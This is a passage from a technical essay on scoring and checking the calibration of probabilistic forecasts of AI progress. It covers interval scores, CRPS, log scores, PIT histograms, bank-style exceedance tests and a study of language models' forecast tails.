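Here *m* is the median, and the sum runs over all *K* intervals. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) shows that this score equals twice the average pinball loss over all the quantiles. The score is in the units of the outcome, and for a forecast with no spread it equals the absolute error. Cotra's forecast scores 4.3 hours if the outcome is 27 hours and 69 hours if it is 100. The rival forecast scores 11 and 42 hours for the same outcomes.

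According to *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of disease forecasting, the weighted interval score is the de facto standard in epidemiology. But Bracher and colleagues note that a 2014 energy-forecasting competition used a version that gives values half as large, so scores from different projects may not be comparable.

### Scores for a full distribution

A full distribution implies a probability of staying below any given level, and the Brier score can grade each of those probabilities. Adding up the results over all levels gives the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS:

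CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*

*F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below *x*, and the bracket equals 1 when *x* is at or above the actual outcome and 0 otherwise. The weighted interval score approaches the CRPS as the forecaster supplies more evenly spaced quantiles. For a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the integral has a simple solution:

CRPS = *σ* × (*z* × (2Φ(*z*) − 1) + 2φ(*z*) − 1/√π), with *z* = (*y* − *μ*)/*σ*

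As before, Φ is the probability below *z* on a standard bell curve, and φ is the curve's height there.

The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, it is

log score = −log₂ *f*(*y*)

Each extra bit means the forecast gave the outcome half as much density. If the outcomes fall into separate categories, such as risk ratings, the score uses the probability of the category that occurred instead of a density.

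The table shows both scores for the earlier pair of lognormal forecasts, which share a median of 20 hours but have log standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.2. The outcomes are measured in doublings, so the formula for a normal distribution applies.

| Outcome | CRPS, narrow forecast | CRPS, wide forecast | Log score, narrow forecast | Log score, wide forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
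| 100 hours | 1.84 | 1.49 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| 500 hours | 4.16 | 3.67 | 21.9 | 7.3 |

The narrow forecast gave almost no probability to an outcome of 500 hours. Its log score there is 15 bits worse than the wide forecast's, compared with 3 bits worse at 100 hours. The gap in CRPS grows only from 0.35 to 0.48 doublings, because the CRPS depends mostly on distance when the outcome is far from the centre. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to scoring software, warns that the CRPS can penalise extreme misses too lightly for this reason.

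### When proper scores disagree

If one forecaster reports the true distribution, every proper score favours that forecaster in the long run. Real forecasts are all somewhat wrong, and different proper scores can rank them differently. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) gives an example in which outcomes follow a standard bell curve and one forecaster makes the spread too wide, another too narrow, by the same factor. If the factor is two, the log score favours the wide forecast by about 0.7 bits per outcome, but the narrow forecast's CRPS is about 7% better.

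Du argues for always including the log score, partly because a forecast with two peaks gets its best CRPS when the outcome lands at the median. This is true even if the median lies in a gap to which the forecaster gave no probability. A forecaster who splits the probability between a slow and a fast trend could therefore get an excellent CRPS when progress falls between them, an outcome the forecaster considered unlikely.

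Bracher and colleagues argue the opposite for decisions where the distance between forecast and outcome matters. They compare two forecasts of demand for hospital beds, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The actual demand is 190. The forecast centred on 60 gets a slightly better log score, because its wider spread makes 190 a little less implausible. The forecast centred on 80 gets the better weighted interval score, 88 against 104, where lower is better. It was also the more useful forecast, because a hospital that prepared for its 95th percentile would have had 128 beds, compared with 118 under the other.

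They also found that two influenza models in a 2016–17 forecasting competition had fairly accurate centres but tails that were much too thin. These models did comparatively well on interval scores and CRPS but exceptionally poorly on the log score. If badly misjudging a single outcome would do great harm, as it may with dangerous capabilities, this is a reason to use the log score even though one miss can dominate the average.

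Organisers sometimes modify the log score to avoid infinite penalties for outcomes given zero probability. The influenza competition replaced any score below −10 with −10, and for several years it also gave credit for probability placed near the outcome. Bracher and colleagues point out that both changes make the score improper. Under the cap, for example, a forecaster who thinks an outcome has a one-in-a-million chance can give it zero probability and get the same score if it happens.

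Grading only one threshold can hide errors in the tail. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked language models to forecast quantities in a simulated strategy game, such as the size of a civilisation's treasury. On the shortest forecasts, more capable models had a better CRPS (a rank correlation of 0.67 with general capability). On the longest forecasts they had a worse one (−0.42), although their Brier scores on yes/no questions improved with capability (0.45). The more capable models had raised their 90th percentiles to follow the growth in these quantities, but the growth often did not continue. They also did worse at forecasting pre-vaccine measles seasons, where Brier scores again did not worsen with capability.

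These errors were overestimates of growth. They matter when scoring forecasts of AI progress because forecasters who have learned to worry about making the upper tail too thin can also make it too thick.

### With three or five quantiles

An analyst can't calculate a log score from quantiles without assuming a curve. The assumption matters most for outcomes beyond the last quantile, where the log score is also most severe. In the earlier example, three curves fitted to the same quartiles gave a 0.3%, 1.7% and 4.8% chance of more than 75 hours. If the outcome did exceed 75 hours, the penalty would be 8.4, 5.9 or 4.4 bits, depending on which curve the analyst had chosen.

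The weighted interval score needs no such assumption, but it covers only the quantiles the forecaster reported, which is another reason to ask for the 5th and 95th percentiles. The pinball loss for the highest quantile is also worth reporting separately, because the average over all quantiles can hide a high loss on that one.

| What the forecaster gave | Suitable score | What it can't test |
|---|---|---|
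| Probability of crossing one level | Brier or log score | Anything about other levels |
| One interval | Interval score | The median, and the shape of the tails |
| Three or five quantiles | Weighted interval score, plus pinball loss for the highest quantile | The shape beyond the outermost quantiles |
| A full distribution | CRPS and log score | Little, if the forecaster chose the tails deliberately |

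Merrill and colleagues instead joined five quantiles (the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles) with straight lines to make a full distribution, then calculated its CRPS. This works well enough in the middle of the distribution, but the analyst still has to decide where the distribution ends.

The Forecasting Research Institute also uses *s-scores*. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe these as scoring rules for quantile forecasts that reward accurate and informative predictions, but they don't give a formula. Under mild conditions, every proper score for a single quantile is the pinball loss, possibly after converting the outcome to another scale. So if s-scores are proper, they belong to the same family as the weighted interval score, although the weights and the scale may differ. Parry and colleagues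 used s-scores to rank 77 respondents on 12 questions and treated the top 15 as the most accurate. With so few questions, some of those 15 probably ranked that high by luck.

### Hours or doublings

All of these scores except the log score depend on the units. Suppose the longest horizon at the end of 2026 were 6 hours. Cotra would win in hours, with an interval score of 70 against the rival's 108, but the rival would narrowly win in doublings, with 7.9 against 8.0. The outcome is half the rival's lower limit and less than half of Cotra's, but neither miss looks large in hours because a horizon can't fall below zero.

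The choice of scale makes less difference here when outcomes are high. The wider forecast scores better on average if the 100-hour outcome has more than about a 26% chance when scoring in doublings, or 21% when scoring in hours. Du shows that differences in log score between forecasts stay the same on any smooth scale, because converting the units multiplies both forecasts' densities at the outcome by the same factor.

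Epidemiologists face the same choice with growing case counts. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) calculates the CRPS on the logarithm of cases, which reduces the influence of the extreme forecasts that models often make during exponential growth. Bracher and colleagues prefer the original units for deaths, because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse error than forecasting 2 when 4 occur.

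Their argument is weaker for time horizons. An extra death matters as much in a large outbreak as in a small one, but an extra hour is a much bigger change for a model with a one-hour horizon than for one with a 100-hour horizon. If errors are scored in hours, one question about a very capable model could also outweigh dozens about weaker ones. Scoring in doublings is therefore the better default, though errors within the range from 2 to 30 minutes should count for less than they would on that scale, because Fithian found that tasks in that range hardly get harder for AI as they get longer.

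Some forecasts are far off even when their errors are measured in doublings. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s for Merrill and colleagues, it mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation, then gave medians about seven million times too high, an error of about 23 doublings. If errors were measured in the original units, a few such forecasts could almost entirely determine the average score.

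If a decision depends on whether models will pass 100 hours, the scorer can grade the forecast probability of passing that level. This probability is the same in hours and in doublings, so the scorer doesn't have to choose between them.

### Scores with a ceiling

Most benchmark scores run from 0% to 100%, so measuring them in doublings makes little sense. Percentage points are simple, but they make changes near the top look small. A rise from 90% to 97% is only seven points, although the model now fails 3% of the tasks instead of 10%. *Log-odds*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), spread out scores near 0% and 100%.

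Suppose two forecasters give 60% intervals of 70–90% and 55–96% for a benchmark score, and the outcome is 93%. Their interval scores, where lower is better, are 35 and 41 in percentage points, so the narrower range wins, but 3.3 and 3.0 in log-odds, so the wider one does. Log-odds make sense if the remaining failures matter, for example because an attack fails unless every step succeeds. However, they are undefined at exactly 0% or 100%, and near 100% they exaggerate the importance of a few faulty questions. Because the choice of scale can decide who wins, the organiser should make it before knowing the result.

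Forecasters lose points on any scale for including impossible values. For example, a RE-Bench interval that reached 2.5 had 0.68 of wasted width above the maximum of about 1.82. A fitted curve can have the same problem if it puts probability on scores above 100%. Forecasters who expect a benchmark to be completely solved should be able to put a block of probability on the maximum, which a smooth curve doesn't allow.

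### Dates that have not arrived

A forecast of when a capability will arrive may take years to resolve, but scorers can grade part of it earlier. The CRPS for an arrival date adds up the Brier scores for the question "Has it happened yet?" over all possible dates, and the answers up to today are known. A score that uses only those answers is still proper if the scorer fixes the cut-off date in advance.

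Suppose one forecaster gives an ability a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 30% chance by the end of 2027, while another gives 2% and 10%. A scorer who adds up the Brier scores for the two year-ends gets these results:

| By the end of 2027 | Forecaster who expects it sooner | Forecaster who expects it later |
|---|---|---|
| The ability has not arrived | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 | 0.0004 + 0.01 ≈ 0.01 |
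| The ability arrived during 2027 | 0.01 + 0.49 = 0.50 | 0.0004 + 0.81 ≈ 0.81 |

Until an ability arrives, forecasters who expect it later score better. A scorer who looks only at abilities that haven't arrived will therefore conclude that forecasters expected them too soon. Looking only at abilities that have arrived creates the opposite bias. A fair comparison includes every question the organiser set, whether or not the ability arrived.

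We also learn little from one early check. In March 2026 Cotra again thought a 10% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of the year was about right, after some other forecasters had called it a bit high. If no company fully automates AI research by then, her forecast will have a Brier score of 0.01. A 1% forecast would have scored 0.0001, and that difference is tiny compared with the penalty for either forecast if it did happen.

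Forecasters often revise their dates long before the outcome is known. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The revision doesn't show that the August forecast was wrong, and each version needs its own score once the dates have passed. The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the scorer has to decide beforehand whether to drop the forecast if such a slowdown happens.

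### What happened to Cotra's forecast

Cotra's median of 24 hours was about 2.3 doublings above the January record. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, covering 1.3 of those doublings with ten months left.

In early March, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours. Part of the evidence came from projects outside METR's tests, in which agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, work that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra thought agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on such precisely specified tasks.

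The latest evidence favours the January forecast. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, close to Cotra's original median and well inside the interval. A horizon of 100 hours would be almost two doublings too high. To reach 100 hours from the February estimate, horizons would have had to double every 3.3 months, slightly faster than the trend Kinniment and colleagues reported.

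But the November figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks. Extending the old set's 12 hours at the recent growth rate gives about 68 hours. With that outcome, Cotra's interval score would be 165 and the rival's would be 78. A guess of 100 hours would also be closer than a median of 24. The old tasks can't be used to check the 68-hour estimate, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on them. More than three-quarters of Cotra's January distribution lay above 16 hours. Cotra expected METR to have trouble making comparable longer tasks, and described the revised guess as applying "if we could measure this".

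A scorer can include this doubt by averaging over plausible outcomes. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human completion times could move horizons on the old tasks by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same applied to the new tasks, a measured horizon of 27 hours could mean a true one anywhere from about 12 to 62. With half of the weight on 27 hours and a quarter on each extreme, Cotra's January forecast has an average interval score of 56 and the rival's has 78. Cotra's still does better, but by less than when the measurement is treated as exact, which gives scores of 25 and 78.

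The March revision can't receive an interval score, because "over 100 hours" has no stated range. A revision should include new quantiles, especially when the forecaster has just been surprised.

### Comparing with a trend line

A score of 4.3 hours means little without a baseline, and a simple one is a trend line with a realistic spread. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) suggests dividing a forecaster's CRPS by the average absolute error of a benchmark model, which gives a ratio that doesn't depend on the units. If the baseline is a distribution, both forecasts should be scored with CRPS. It is best to average over all questions before dividing, because averaging separate ratios gives too much weight to questions where the baseline happened to be nearly perfect.

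*EpiFlow* uses a relative version of the weighted interval score. It takes the ratio of average scores for every pair of forecasting models, then gives each model the geometric mean of its ratios. The baseline is a standard statistical model that extrapolates from past values.

The baseline for AI progress is hard to choose because it depends on the assumed doubling time. At the long-run doubling time of 196 days, Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4.8 hours would grow to about 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR also reported a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, or 89 days with an enlarged task suite. These give about 62 and 110 hours. METR published those figures two weeks after Cotra's forecast, so the 89-day baseline would rely on information that Cotra didn't have. The 109-day trend used the older suite, and a forecaster could have estimated something like it in January.

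The table gives the weighted interval scores in hours. Each baseline has a standard deviation of 0.85 doublings, as in the earlier example of a forecast one year ahead.

| Forecast | If the outcome is 27 hours | If it is 68 hours | If it is 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| January forecast (median 24) | 4.3 | 37 | 69 |
| Invented rival (median 24) | 11 | 25 | 42 |
| Long-run trend (median 20) | 5.1 | 42 | 74 |
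| Trend since 2024 (median 62) | 27 | 11 | 21 |

Cotra's forecast beats the long-run trend for all three outcomes, but by only 7 to 15%. Cotra had started from that trend and raised the median a little because recent progress might be faster, and the adjustment helped. The January forecast scores much better than the trend since 2024 if the outcome is 27 hours, but much worse for the two higher outcomes. Because there is only one outcome, and doubt about how to measure it, the comparison can't show whether Cotra judged the trend well or was lucky that the new tasks gave a lower number.

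## Checking calibration and tails with few outcomes

Scores show which of two forecasts did better, but not whether to take a forecaster's 90th percentile at face value. That depends on *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Checking calibration is mostly counting, but this is difficult for AI capabilities because few forecasts have known outcomes yet, and those outcomes tend to be correlated.

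### Counting misses

The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside the stated intervals. A calibrated forecaster who gives ten 80% intervals will miss twice on average, but luck can easily produce more misses or fewer. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of exactly *k* misses in *n* intervals is

P(*k* misses) = C(*n*, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of *n*. For ten intervals, three misses or more occur 32% of the time by luck, and five or more only 3%. Three misses are therefore hardly evidence of anything, while five are a good reason for doubt.

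An overconfident forecaster can easily pass this test. If the forecaster's 80% intervals actually contain the outcome 60% of the time, five or more misses out of ten occur in only 37% of cases. A threshold of three misses would flag 83% of such forecasters, but also 32% of calibrated ones. The test becomes useful with 50 independent intervals, where a threshold of 16 misses flags 90% of these overconfident forecasters and 3% of calibrated ones.

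Evaluators should count misses above the interval separately from misses below it. If a forecaster gives 80% intervals, with 10% on each side, ten misses in 50 is the expected number. But if all ten are above, the forecaster has been expecting too little progress. A calibrated forecaster's ten misses would all fall on the same side with a probability of only 1 in 512. When the forecast is for an arrival date, an arrival before the interval counts as a miss above, because it also means more capability than the forecaster expected.

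Checking quantiles further out in the tail takes many more outcomes. The chance of seeing at least one outcome above a correct 95th percentile (an *exceedance*) in *n* independent questions is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which reaches 95% only at *n* = 59. Reaching the same chance takes 29 questions for a 90th percentile and 299 for a 99th. For the same reason, a record with no exceedances is weak evidence that the percentile is high enough. If outcomes exceed a stated 95th percentile 14% of the time, a run of 20 questions will still contain no exceedance about 5% of the time.

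### Where each outcome landed

A miss count ignores how far inside or outside the range an outcome fell. The *probability integral transform*, or PIT, is the quantile of the forecast at which the outcome landed:

PIT = *F*(*y*)

A forecast's PIT value is *F*(*y*), the probability it gave to an outcome at or below the actual outcome *y*. A lognormal curve through Cotra's January forecast puts a time horizon of 27 hours at about the 58th percentile, 68 hours at the 96th and 100 hours at the 99th. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. Other shapes point to particular errors. The table shows the share of outcomes that would fall in each fifth of the forecast if actual outcomes followed a bell curve.

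| Error in the forecasts | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Spread half what it should be | 34% | 11% | 10% | 11% | 34% |
| Spread twice what it should be | 5% | 26% | 39% | 26% | 5% |
| Centre one standard deviation too low | 3% | 7% | 12% | 21% | 56% |
| Only the upper half too narrow, by a factor of two | 20% | 20% | 15% | 11% | 34% |

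Overconfidence produces a U-shaped histogram, excessive caution produces a hump in the middle, and bias produces a slope. The pattern to look for in forecasts of dangerous capabilities is in the last row, where the lower half of the histogram looks fine but far too many outcomes fall at the top.

Ten outcomes are too few for a histogram of PIT values, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 48% chance of leaving at least one of five bars empty. Listing the ten values in order and looking for clusters near 0 or 1 works better.

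A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are good either. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, discuss a forecaster who knows the correct bell curve for each question but blends it with a copy shifted one standard deviation up or down, depending on a coin toss. Every forecast is biased, but the errors cancel exactly and the histogram is flat. Someone who underestimates progress in coding and overestimates it in robotics could get a similar result, so separate histograms for different kinds of ability are useful when there are enough questions. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) describes a flat histogram as fairly weak evidence. It is especially weak for extremes, which occupy only the far end of the last bar.

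### One fast year moves every question

All the calculations so far assume independent outcomes, but the outcomes of questions about AI usually aren't independent. If developers find a better way to train models, scores on coding, mathematics and hacking benchmarks may all exceed the forecasts in the same year. A forecaster who underestimated that one development could miss on ten questions because of a single mistake.

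The next table gives the results for ten 80% intervals from a calibrated forecaster when a shared factor causes part of every error. The last column gives the number of independent questions that would measure the miss rate as well as these ten intervals do.

| Correlation between errors | No misses | Three or more | Five or more | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 32% | 3% | 10 |
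| 0.5 | 24% | 30% | 12% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 48% | 28% | 18% | 2 |

The average number of misses is two in every row, but correlation makes both very good and very bad years more common. Five misses are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they first appeared, because they happen by luck 12% or 18% of the time, depending on the correlation. A year with no misses is even less informative, since it occurs nearly half the time at a correlation of 0.8.

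The last column comes from a standard formula:

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* is the correlation between misses, which is lower than the correlation between the errors themselves (0.16 in the middle row and 0.45 in the bottom one). As *n* grows, the effective sample approaches 1/*r*. A hundred questions like those in the middle row would therefore be worth only about six independent ones. Nobody has enough years of data to estimate *r* well for AI benchmarks, so a sensible scorer would try several values, and would report results by year as well as by question.

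Adding forecasters doesn't make calibration easier to check, because a question has only one outcome however many people answer it. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, analysed 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI that had attracted more than 10,000 forecasts. The community's average Brier score was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Metaculus then simulated the outcomes many times, assuming that the community's probabilities were exactly right and the questions independent. The simulated scores were worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the community's score was consistent with perfect calibration. Allowing for dependence between questions would spread the simulated scores further and make miscalibration even harder to detect.

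### The exceedance test for banks

Banking regulators run a formal test of this kind. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) introduced it for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. Each day the bank states a figure that its losses should exceed on only 1% of days. Under the current rules, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, supervisors count how often losses exceeded the stated figure over 250 trading days and put the bank in one of three zones.

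| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | Generally none |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | A higher capital requirement, rising with the count |
| Red | 10 or more | The largest increase, and possibly a ban on using the model |

The amber zone exists because no single cut-off works well. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* calculates that an accurate model has five or more exceedances 10.8% of the time. A model whose losses exceed the stated figure twice as often as they should has fewer than five 43.9% of the time. Moving the cut-off reduces one of these errors and increases the other.

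The guidance also gives a rule for other sample sizes. The amber zone begins at the first count for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many exceedances or fewer, and the red zone begins where that chance reaches at least 99.99%. For 20 independent AI questions with a stated 95th percentile, green would be up to two exceedances, amber three to five, and red six or more. A forecaster whose 95th percentiles are exceeded three times as often as they should be would still land in the green zone 40% of the time. Even so, fixed zones are worth borrowing because they set the acceptable number of exceedances before the outcomes are known.

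Another rule worth copying is that a day counts as an exceedance if the bank can't produce the risk figure or the profit and loss to compare it with. Applied to AI forecasts, this rule would penalise a forecaster who skipped the 95th percentile on the hardest questions.

The big difference is that a bank gets about 250 new outcomes a year, while a forecaster who predicts the best score on one benchmark each January gets one. The Basel tables also assume that each day's outcome is independent of the others. One surprise could easily cause six exceedances among twenty AI questions from the same year, so after a red result, someone should ask what the misses have in common before rejecting the forecaster.

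### Grading only the surprises

If people judge forecasters only on the few extreme outcomes that occur, the forecasters' best strategy is to always predict disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) introduce this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with the case of L'Aquila, Italy, where an earthquake killed 309 people in 2009. A court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, but an appeal later cleared the scientists.

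They demonstrate it with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster can know and a larger part that nobody can. A perfect forecaster uses everything knowable. An "extremist" has the same information but adds 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. An unconditional forecaster knows only the overall distribution.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only |
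|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

Lower scores are better, so the extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. An outcome usually gets into the top 5% partly through luck that no honest forecaster could predict. When the outcome is 2, for example, the perfect forecast is centred on 0.67 on average and the extremist's on 3.17, which is slightly closer to 2.

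The reversal also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four economic models' forecasts of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they kept only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense.

Scoring forecasts only when an extreme outcome occurs turns a proper scoring rule into an improper one. Someone graded only when the time horizon exceeds 100 hours does best by giving no probability to anything lower. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that such a forecaster isn't penalized for exaggerating, because no one checks the forecast when the extreme event doesn't occur. Listing AI abilities that arrived surprisingly early and praising whoever predicted them creates the same incentive.

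Judging calibration from the worst-scoring questions causes a related distortion, because any forecaster will tend to look overconfident on them. In the discussion under the Metaculus analysis, someone from the platform observed that the community had been overconfident on its worst numerical AI questions. The commenter also pointed to the calibration record for all numerical AI questions, which is much better evidence.

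Selecting questions by the *forecast* is safe because the selection doesn't depend on what happened. For example, a scorer can take every question on which the forecaster gave at least a 20% chance of a very high result and count how often such a result occurred.

### Giving the upper tail more weight

A scorer who cares mostly about high outcomes can keep every question and change the score instead. The *threshold-weighted CRPS* gives a weight to each of the Brier scores that the CRPS adds up:

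twCRPS = ∫ *w*(*x*) × (*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*

If *w* is 1 above a chosen level and 0 below it, only the forecast's upper tail affects the score. Questions with ordinary outcomes still count, because a forecaster who gave too much probability to high levels scores worse on them. In the simulation, this score restores the correct order for the top 5%: 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist.

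When extreme outcomes are rare, the score can favor a forecast whose tail is much too thin. The earlier pair of forecasts both had a median of 20 hours, with log standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.2. If only levels above 100 hours are weighted, the wide forecast scores 0.0035 doublings worse than the narrow one when the outcome is below 100 hours, and 0.10 doublings better when the outcome is 200 hours. One 200-hour outcome therefore offsets about 29 outcomes below 100 hours, but until it occurs, the narrow forecast scores better on every question.

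Lerch and colleagues found this effect in a test with 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution. One forecast had a tail that was much too thin, and the other was an equal mixture of that forecast and the truth. As they raised the level at which the weighting began, the threshold-weighted score favored the better forecast less often and the thin-tailed one more often. Unweighted scores were generally about as good as weighted ones at telling forecasts apart. For a set of 20 or 30 AI questions, the weighting should therefore start at a level that several outcomes will probably pass, and the unweighted score should appear beside the weighted one.

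### What an average score cannot detect

More data would solve that problem, but it would not make scores a reliable test of a forecast's tails. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, for any proper scoring rule, two forecasts can have almost the same expected score even when their tails are very different.

The proof uses a mixture. Start with the true distribution *G* and any distribution *F* with a heavier tail, and forecast *F* with a small weight *λ* and *G* with the rest. However small *λ* is, the mixture has the heavy tail of *F*, because far enough out almost all of its probability comes from *F*. But its expected score exceeds the best possible one by at most

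*λ*/(1 − *λ*) × (a constant that depends on *F* and *G*)

which shrinks to zero with *λ*. For example, let one forecaster give practically no chance to a time horizon above 1,000 hours, while another is identical except for a 1% chance of a breakthrough well past that level. Each time no breakthrough occurs, the second forecaster's log score is worse by only log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits. A developer deciding whether to prepare for a breakthrough might care a great deal about the difference between 0% and 1%, but it would hardly affect the ranking.

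Allen and colleagues show that combining several proper scores doesn't avoid the result. But the result applies only to properties of the extreme tail, such as how fast the probabilities eventually shrink. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that high quantiles can still have suitable scores, so the pinball loss remains a valid way to grade a 95th percentile. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

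Allen and colleagues suggest checking tail calibration directly, by splitting it into two questions about some high level *t*. One is whether outcomes pass *t* as often as forecast. If the forecasts for 40 questions gave an average chance of 10%, about four outcomes should pass. The other is whether the outcomes that do pass go as far beyond *t* as forecast. For each of them, the scorer calculates where it landed within the part of the forecast above *t*:

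excess PIT = (*F*(*y*) − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *F*(*t*))

With *t* at 100 hours, an outcome of 200 hours is at the 69th percentile of the wide forecast's tail and the 98th percentile of the narrow one's. Expressed as fractions, these percentiles should also be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

A forecast can pass one check and fail the other. If its tail has the right shape but a tenth of the right probability, it fails only the first. A forecaster who gives extreme outcomes the right average probability but assigns it to the wrong questions still passes the first check. Allen and colleagues demonstrate the method on European rainfall, which provides new outcomes every day. With AI questions, a scorer can usually run the first check but can't learn much from the second with only four exceedances.

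### Language models and the upper tail

In the May 2026 strategy-game study by Merrill and colleagues, more capable language models had a worse CRPS on the longest forecasts but better Brier scores on yes/no questions. The choice of check can therefore matter a great deal even when there are plenty of outcomes. The study used games of Freeciv played entirely by AI players. Merrill and colleagues stopped each game partway and gave the language models a written report of the world so far, and the models then forecast six quantities, such as treasury, territory and number of technologies, at seven later points. The games were new, so no model could have learned the results in training. The main comparison covered 28 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, with about 330 numerical questions at each horizon.

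The yes/no questions were separate from the numerical ones, so Merrill and colleagues also derived yes/no probabilities from the numerical forecasts, using the median outcome as the cut-off. For the four quantities that can fall as well as rise, the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.50 when accuracy was measured by Brier score and −0.51 when it was measured by CRPS. Both scores were applied to the same forecasts, so only the scoring can explain the reversal.

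They found the same pattern in 1,339 measles seasons in US states from 1928 to 1962. For forecasts 16 weeks ahead, the correlation was −0.40 by CRPS but positive by Brier score at all nine cut-offs they tried, including one at the 90th percentile of outcomes.

Capable models seem to have set their 90th percentiles too low. Outcomes should exceed a 90th percentile 10% of the time, but they did so 39% of the time in the longest game forecasts and 79% of the time in the measles forecasts. More capable models gave higher 90th percentiles and came closer to the right rate, with correlations of +0.53 and +0.54. They scored worse on CRPS because their higher percentiles were often far above the outcome on ordinary questions, and the large penalties for this outweighed the gains elsewhere.

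The units probably matter here. On the measles forecasts, a few capable models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while some of the best models averaged about 400. Such overshoots would count for much less if errors were measured in doublings rather than cases.

Further experiments narrowed down the cause. In 50 simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention, the correlation by CRPS was −0.62, but it was +0.61 in series that grew linearly and then dropped. The reversal therefore requires an accelerating trend that later breaks, not just a crash. AI capabilities might follow that pattern if progress slows.

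The evidence has several limits:

- The main correlation of −0.42 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.72 to −0.02, and some of the 28 models are near-copies of each other. Keeping only the most capable model from each of 16 release families strengthened it to −0.68.
- All four quantities that can fall showed the reversal and the other two didn't. The paper gives this split a 1-in-64 chance if the signs were random, but an appendix warns that the real chance is higher because all six quantities come from the same games.
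- Merrill and colleagues chose their housing, hyperinflation and COVID-19 series because growth had broken in them. This is selection by outcome, which favours anyone who expects a crash. The measles seasons don't have this problem.
- Influenza showed no reversal. Telling the models that the measles numbers described a communicable disease reduced the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08.

None of the questions concerned AI, and newer models may behave differently. The more capable models did better on questions about whether a fixed threshold would be passed, so the results don't support choosing a less capable model to forecast whether AI will pass a fixed capability threshold. The results are a reason to check a model's whole distribution before using it to estimate how far past the threshold AI might go.

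### If the tail is out of reach

The far tail of an AI forecast is almost impossible to test, so its probabilities are close to being just opinions. It takes 299 independent outcomes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one above the 99th percentile, and there won't be that many separate years of AI progress to observe. The 80th and 90th percentiles are easier to test, because the same chance takes only 14 and 29 independent outcomes. Forecasters can also get more outcomes in three ways, each with its own weakness.

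*Backtests* apply a forecasting method to the past. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, collected 6,707 questions from forecasting tournaments, together with an archive of news articles sorted by date. A language model can answer a resolved question using only articles from before the outcome. This works only if the model's training data also ends before the outcome, and people can't do it because they remember what happened. A trend line is easier to backtest. The analyst fits it to the models released by some past date, predicts the next record, and repeats. But *WeirdML Time Horizons* has only nine steps between record-setting models, and even if the forecasts' 95th percentile were correct, there would be only a 37% chance of any of the nine results exceeding it. The analyst may also have chosen the method because it fits that history.

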